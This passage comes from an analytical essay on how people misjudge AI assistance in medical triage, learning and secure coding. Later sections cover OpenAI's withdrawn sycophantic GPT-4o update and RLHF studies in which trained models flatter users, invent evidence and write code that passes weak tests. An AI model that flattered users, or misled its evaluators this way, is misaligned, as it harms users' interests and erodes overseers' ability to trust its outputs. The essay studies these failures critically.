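| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

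The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. If a third of chatbot users named one, that ratio implies about 47% of the control group did. The chatbots made no significant difference to how well people chose the level of care. Across all groups, about 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

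The fall from 95% to less than 35% is more striking, but choosing the right level of care probably matters more to a patient, because someone who goes to the hospital in time can be diagnosed there. The models were also much worse at this task. A participant who gave the model the whole scenario and followed its choice exactly would have been right only about 56% of the time.

### Where the information was lost

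On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of attempts when they had the full scenario. So in roughly 26% of cases, the models didn't mention one, because a person was describing the problem. In at least another 34%, the models mentioned one but the participant didn't name it.

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

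Two other participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces one exchange, in which GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark, quiet room. It told the other participant to seek emergency care. Only this second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed, but Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began, and the other symptoms were worrying enough on their own.

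*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure, arguing that models learn to continue the text they are given, which doesn't teach them to notice what is missing. The trial can't confirm this, but developers can at least build chatbots that ask more questions, and users may not mind. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), laypeople valued a model that asked about their situation first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

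Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions they received. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of which were on the list. This was only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Someone who copied every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time.

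The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to chatbots giving inaccurate and inconsistent information. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford lab ran the trial, says instead that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. The trial's conversations support both accounts, because most contained a right answer but about two thirds of the conditions the models suggested were wrong.

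A health service couldn't have predicted these results from the usual tests. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they mostly did poorly on different scenarios from real people.

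### What the participants thought

After the task, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. Yet they had chosen the right level of care no more often than the control group and were worse at naming conditions. A health service that piloted GPT-4o and asked patients whether they would recommend it could easily mistake their approval for evidence that it had helped them.

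The trial doesn't measure a perception gap, because a recommendation isn't an estimate of how much the chatbot improved someone's answers. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they had little besides the conversation to base a recommendation on. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ were no more likely than the control group to recommend language models, so using a chatbot doesn't always increase approval.

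Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group that they had judged the urgency correctly, and users of Command R+ were less confident, so the chatbots did not make people overconfident in their own decisions. Across the trial, people tended to be more confident when they were right, so their confidence gave some indication of whether their answers were correct.

### Whether people can tell good answers from bad

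The Oxford participants had to describe a problem before they could judge the reply. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), participants only judged finished answers. The MIT-led team took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers sorted 56% of them into a high-accuracy group and the other 44% into a low-accuracy group.

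In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each with one answer chosen at random. The pool of 90 answers had 30 by doctors, 30 accurate ones by the AI and 30 less accurate ones by the AI. The screen did not show who had written each answer. A separate group of 98 people tried to guess, and they were right 50% to 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The answers were similar in length, so length was little help in guessing.

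| Answer written by | Readers who judged it valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the more accurate AI answers slightly higher, but the difference is too small to be much use. They would call 95 out of 100 accurate answers valid, and 87 out of 100 less accurate ones. An answer they call valid therefore has a 52% chance of coming from the accurate group, compared with 50% for an answer picked at random. Rejections are more informative, because 13 of every 18 rejected answers would be less accurate ones, but readers rejected few answers.

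The title's claim that people overtrust these answers depends on how bad the "low accuracy" answers were. An answer could be placed in that group even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues later compared ratings, physicians who knew the source scored the AI well below the doctors, while six others who didn't know found no significant difference. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been acceptable, and readers may have been right to trust them.

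The preference for AI over doctors is even weaker evidence. As PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out, the doctors were contributing to an online forum, mostly as volunteers, and may not have given their best answers. The readers were only imagining themselves as the patient, so they may have been less careful than someone who was ill.

Newer models don't seem to have made answers easier to judge. In one experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences and scored ChatGPT highest on accuracy and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favorably, with little difference between them. They also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them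 as more accurate and complete. But they trusted Gemini's answers more when those answers were more accurate. Ten people are too few to settle which pattern is typical. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an experiment with 46 physicians, suggests that medical training doesn't fully protect against misjudging answers either.

### Failed conversations and misplaced trust

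The Oxford and MIT results show different problems. Many Oxford participants had a right answer on the screen and didn't use it, which can't be explained by people trusting chatbots too much with their health. The MIT readers had no conversation that could go wrong, so their only possible mistake was to believe a bad answer or reject a good one.

The right fix depends on the cause of the problem. Warning people to be skeptical of a chatbot might protect them from bad answers, but it could also lead them to dismiss good advice to go to the hospital. A chatbot that asks better questions would help when information is missing, but not when people can't recognize a wrong answer. Neither study tested whether trust came from flattery.

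High ratings also don't always lead to action. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Respondents trusted the various sources about equally, but only 30 of the 63 had followed the chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Only 12 had checked the information elsewhere, so checking doesn't explain the lower rate. The numbers are small and rely on people's memory of what they did.

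### Strong diagnosis and newer models

AI systems now outperform doctors on many difficult diagnostic cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included actual emergency department cases.

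MAI-DxO can ask questions and order tests, so it doesn't need all the facts at the start. When it asks about a published case, it gets a usable answer, but a frightened person at home may not know which detail matters, may play down the pain, and can't order a scan. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", the distance between a vague complaint and a description a clinician could use. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* covers a Mass General Brigham study in which models did well on complete cases but poorly on the limited information available early on.

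Members of the public also need a different comparison from the one in Microsoft's study, which is between an AI and doctors. They need to know whether the chatbot is better than a search engine or the health service's website. A system could diagnose far better than any doctor and still be of little help to someone who would have gone to the emergency room anyway.

All three models in the Oxford trial are now old, and newer ones may well be better at drawing out what patients leave unsaid. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and most newer tests still don't involve users. Dennstädt's *ChatGPT Health* reports that researchers gave OpenAI's health service of the same name 60 written cases and found worrying deficiencies in how it judged urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared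 three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, and GPT-5.5 did best. Many of the answers were accurate and safe, but all three models sometimes underestimated the urgency, particularly in acute and high-risk cases.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can interview patients safely under supervision. But the study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot left patients better off.

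A much larger trial in China could answer that more directly. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people. According to the summary on Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, participants first guessed without help and then used either a search engine or the AI model DeepSeek. The researchers could measure how much each person's answer improved, and whether it improved more with AI than with search. They finished the trial in July 2025 but don't seem to have published the results.

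## Students and programmers who overrate work done with AI

A student who has a chatbot do her homework gets a good mark that week and may not find out what she failed to learn until the exam. A programmer can release code with a security flaw that nobody exploits for years. Unlike METR's programmers, who misjudged time they had already spent, these users would have to judge consequences that haven't happened yet, so paying closer attention while they work might not help.

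The student overestimates what she can do without the assistant, while the programmer overestimates the code written with it. Researchers can test the student's skill by taking the assistant away, and the code by inspecting it. A better model should make the code safer, but it won't necessarily teach the student anything and could give her even less reason to practice.

### Practice and exam scores in mathematics

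*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students practiced problems. The students then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

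The researchers randomly assigned classes to three conditions for the practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, along with instructions designed with teachers to give hints instead of answers.

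| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as the others |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | They had done significantly better |

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT Base users scored 17% lower on the exam than students without AI but didn't notice the loss. If students without AI averaged 50 points, GPT Base users would have averaged about 42. GPT Tutor users thought they had improved, but the exam showed no improvement. The students' beliefs ranked the two chatbots correctly, so a school could have used them to choose between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, but not to judge whether either was better than a textbook.

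Most GPT Base users asked for the answer, and GPT-4 got it right only about half the time. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, GPT-4's method was wrong on 42% of problems and its arithmetic on 8%. Newer models would make far fewer of these mistakes, but copying a correct solution still isn't much practice. The trial can't show how much of the loss came from copying and how much from errors, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both respects.

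The trial also covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still new. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the results don't show what students remembered at the end of the term.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job face a similar problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The participants were 52 programmers who regularly used the language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

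The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, though the paper also reports the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second, so a manager who saw only the finished work would have preferred the AI group even though it had learned less.

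The typical programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for those without it. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned Trio partly by working through their own mistakes. If so, AI felt helpful partly because it spared programmers useful practice.

The AI group's results varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

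| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
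| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also very small. Someone who handed over all the coding therefore might not have scored 65% by asking about concepts instead. Still, some people learned the library well with an assistant that would have done everything for them if asked.

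Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers seem to have noticed the problem. Those with AI gave lower ratings of how much they had learned, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them how little they knew. They also had little reason to study Trio, because the researchers told them to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150. Someone who will need the library again at work might take more care to learn it.

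Another experiment suggests that people may also try less hard once they lose the assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with AI at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, those who had used AI solved 76% and the others 89%. Those who had used AI also skipped more problems, so some of the difference may be due to lost patience rather than ability.

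### Trials in which AI improved learning

Tutoring systems have produced large gains in other trials. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their dorms as in their usual class, and in less time. They also felt more engaged and motivated, so a survey would have correctly identified the better method. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, scores rose 17% for those given mathematics hints written by ChatGPT and about 2% for those given no help.

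Whether AI helps people learn may depend on whether they still do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of about 84% of the comparison group. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a purpose-built tutoring environment gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those who used a plain assistant. Their advantage over learners whose AI acted as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance.

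An ordinary chatbot can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI, and 68% of those did. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had not been given access scored 56.3%, and those who had scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the difference was still 5.1 points.

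Students with access to AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, but about the same time overall. Contractor and Reyes warn that this may not happen outside the laboratory, where many students use AI to finish sooner. How students used AI also seems to have mattered. Those who had it do the work for them wrote better essays on the first day, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote without AI.

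After the second test, the students estimated how much access to AI had changed their own score, or would have changed it.

| | Estimated effect on own score | Measured effect | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without access | 25.2 points | 5.1 points | 20.1 points |
| Students with access | 3.8 points | 5.1 points | −1.3 points |

With experience, these students' average estimate came close to the truth, unlike those of METR's programmers or the participants in the experiments on everyday tasks, possibly because the students had just taken a test without AI and had some idea of what they had retained. They were still not very accurate judges, since they thought they had answered 37% of the questions correctly when the true average was 51%, and they estimated that AI had raised other students' scores by 10.6 points.

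### Confidence in insecure code

Programmers can usually tell when code doesn't run, but insecure code often works until someone attacks it. The best-known experiment on whether AI users notice insecure code is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). It tested codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its 47 participants were mostly university students. A randomly chosen 33 of them got the assistant, and everyone could search the web.

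| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Limiting access to files in one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

Only 14 people worked without AI, so each accounts for about seven percentage points in that group's results. Some of the gap on the signing task comes from answers too broken or unclear for the researchers to judge. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect of AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that this early assistant made code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests.

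On every task, people with AI rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One participant with AI received encryption code that worked but didn't return the tag a recipient needs to check that nobody has altered the message. Because the code left the tag out, the participant assumed it wasn't necessary. Another wrote tests and submitted the code after it passed, but the tests checked only whether the code worked.

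Participants who trusted the assistant less were more likely to give secure answers. On the file-access task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the AI 4.0 on average, while those with secure answers rated it 1.5. Only about four people using the AI solved that task securely, but the pattern was similar on the other tasks. People who distrusted the assistant may have checked its code more carefully or known more about security from the start.

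### Later experiments on code security

Other experiments with early assistants had less worrying results. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, Egli and Balebako (2026) cite a randomized trial by Sandoval and colleagues in which AI helped novices write working code without making it less secure. Egli and Balebako argue that findings often conflict because researchers use different methods. The Sandoval trial, for instance, used a single task in C, and C was the only language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm.

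The closest successor to the Stanford experiment used professionals and a newer model. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 freelance developers and told them their code would be judged on security as well as function. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission.

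Copilot greatly helped developers write working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, in 23 minutes on average, compared with only 10 of 22 without it, who took 62 minutes. But none of the code was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, for example, nobody's code checked that the server's name matched its security certificate, which could let an attacker impersonate the server.

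The developers were overconfident with or without AI. After each task, they rated whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed for only three of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and eight of the 44 written without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who gave a neutral answer may have had doubts, so the rest were not necessarily all overconfident. Still, the results suggest that much of the overconfidence Perry and colleagues found comes from how hard it is to tell whether code is secure, and that AI may add little to that overconfidence.

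Only seven developers mentioned security in their prompts, and five of them had copied the words from the task description. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code based on security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards and 42% of the missing name checks, but it left most of the flaws in the Gmail code. A developer who already believes the code is secure has little reason to ask for such improvements.

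Experience may not solve this. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers and found that AI shifted their thinking about security from when they wrote code to when they reviewed it. Those who had learned to program before AI tools were common did not reliably do better. Reviewing code requires the ability to spot errors, which was the skill that the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had lost most. Losing that skill can later lead to flaws in the product.

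### What newer models have changed

Tests of the models themselves show some improvement. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a repeat of an early Copilot test, in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. Veracode, which sells software security products, gives models 80 coding tasks and checks whether the results are secure. In October 2025, it recorded pass rates of 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, the highest at that time (Veracode, 2025).

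Progress since then has been uneven. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest of 11 newer models, at 68%, while six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. The average for all the models Veracode has tested has barely changed, from 55% to 56%. Veracode benefits when companies worry about insecure code, and the results date from the summer, so they don't cover the latest models. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a separate test, BaxBench, in which about half of the working server programs AI generated were open to attack.

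Users could easily miss how slowly security has improved, because they mostly see whether the code works. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that coding models did no better on Veracode's test than general ones, averaging 51% against 52%. A programmer who notices that a new assistant makes fewer mistakes may reasonably trust it more, but she can't assume its code is safer to the same degree.

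These tests don't show that AI makes software less secure, because they include no human programmers doing the same tasks. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, people without AI also wrote insecure code, but they finished less of it. If an assistant doubles the number of working programs a team releases and the share with a serious flaw stays the same, the team will release twice as many flawed programs, even if every programmer is right that the code is no worse than before.

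## The ChatGPT update that tested well with users and was withdrawn

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, it had test scores, expert opinions and randomized comparisons with real users, but it still released a version that it had to withdraw within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users or flatter them at the cost of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

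Nobody can calculate a perception gap for this case, because neither account includes figures for how much users liked the update or how much worse its answers were. OpenAI's conclusion that releasing it was a mistake is better grounded than any estimate of that gap would be.

### What changed in training

To prepare an update, OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and trains the model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

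The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest correction scores one point higher than a flattering reply on the primary signal, but two points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 20% and the primary signal has the rest, the correction wins by 0.4 points. If the ratings have a weight of 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points.

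OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it's unclear how much.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit her job can press thumbs-up as soon as she reads an encouraging answer. If, three months later, she regrets quitting, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

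### The tests and the decision to release

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they largely left out people seeking reassurance.

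OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing one. These users seemed to like the update. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had tried several candidates and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

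An A/B test is a randomized trial, so it avoids many of the problems with surveys of office workers. But this test could only show that the new version caused people to give better ratings and return more often, not that its advice was better, because it didn't measure the quality of the advice. User ratings had also helped to train the model, so if users tended to reward flattery, that bias affected both the training and the test.

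In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves. Some of them said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which is also based on the New York Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

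Both accounts say that some staff had misgivings and that favorable user data outweighed them. OpenAI says it launched the model because of positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which notes that the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reports that evidence of users coming back took priority over the team's concerns. Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake in the process.

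The testers' unease was a better warning than the favorable averages, even though it was also an impression. The testers were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for its behavior, which discourage sycophancy, while ordinary users only had to decide whether they liked a reply. The testers also spent a long time with the model, so they could notice a pattern that might look harmless in any single answer.

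This is only one case, though, and it is being judged in hindsight. If testers also say that half of all good updates feel slightly off, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its second account, but it doesn't say how often testers had complained about the others. Even without that figure, it could have held the update for a few days and tested specifically for what was bothering the testers, since a warning may deserve more weight than the same amount of praise.

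### The withdrawal and the promised changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

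User feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend, so users' impressions helped expose the problem as well as hide it. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes the New York Times report that people in the A/B tests had liked HH but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it after its release. The most vocal users may not be typical. An average can also rise when many people like a change slightly and a few dislike it intensely, and those few are more likely to complain in public.

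After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and try some updates with volunteers first in an "alpha" test. It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In training, it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

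Some of these promises address the cause better than others. Volunteers for an alpha test probably like ChatGPT more than most people do, and they would again be reporting what they like. Measuring long-term satisfaction gives people time to discover that the advice was bad, but it still relies on how they feel about the model. A sycophancy test is more promising because it can measure how often the model endorses something false, whether or not the user enjoys it.

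Outsiders can't easily check the most important promise, because a release that OpenAI blocks may leave no public trace. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports that OpenAI is putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when they are wrong. This shows that OpenAI is still paying attention to the problem, but not whether its release process works. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users complain ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, but the reporter's own five test prompts suggested otherwise. Five prompts are a small sample, and the users' complaints are also impressions.

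### How training for approval makes approval less informative

Approval is usually some evidence of quality, because many bad answers are visibly bad. Training on approval removes those answers first, since they get low scores, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones that people overlook or even like. The model may have improved overall, but approval has become a worse guide to which of its answers are right.

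*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's preferences. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, *r*, so that a larger difference in score means a higher chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behavior. In the idealized version, this multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power *βr*, where *β* is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

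Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the other 80%. People choose an agreeing reply over a correction 60% of the time. Under the usual formula for turning preferences into scores, agreement then scores higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, so each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 1.5.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Replies that agree with the false belief | Replies that correct it | Comparisons the trained chatbot wins against the original |
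|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 55% |
| 10 | 94% | 6% | 57% |

With the strongest training in this example, a mild preference for agreement almost eliminates corrections. If the same kind of people then compared the two chatbots in an A/B test, they would prefer the worse one 57% of the time, and the developer could cite that result to justify releasing it.

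Real preferences don't always favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had publicly available reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it for each question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the chatbot more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, it made the chatbot less sycophantic. Training on approval therefore doesn't necessarily produce flattery, though the study didn't include OpenAI's own reward signals.

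Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that ratings reward agreement more when the rater also wrote the prompt, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. This is a reason to be especially wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since ChatGPT users are rating replies to their own messages, while a paid rater may be judging someone else's conversation.

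People's ratings can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings that researchers use for this kind of training. For 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, but a developer who treats every rating as a considered preference will train on a lot of noise.

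### Evaluators misled by trained models

The best-known experiment on this problem predates the ChatGPT update and used small models that are now obsolete. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and 10 engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

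The researchers trained the story model with either a task-specific reward model or a general one trained on people's votes on chatbots.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
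| Wrong answers people accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval but barely changed how often the models were right. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that, for the story model with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 while approval rose by 9.4. With the task-specific reward, people judging the story model did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they weren't being lazy. Training had made the story model better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The program-writing model produced code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tended to write.

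The training setup behind this seemingly strong demonstration had serious flaws. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. With this setup, the model being trained could only learn to sound right. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw it gain reward while losing accuracy.

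The critics repeated only one of the three setups, the one with the general reward, and did not repeat the human judgments. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argue that companies with less computing power also shorten their training texts, and that real people don't have time to check long documents either. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since a ChatGPT user asking about a dispute with her sister may be unable to check the answer, and the model has heard only her side. But the error rates shouldn't be taken as typical of models that have the information they need.

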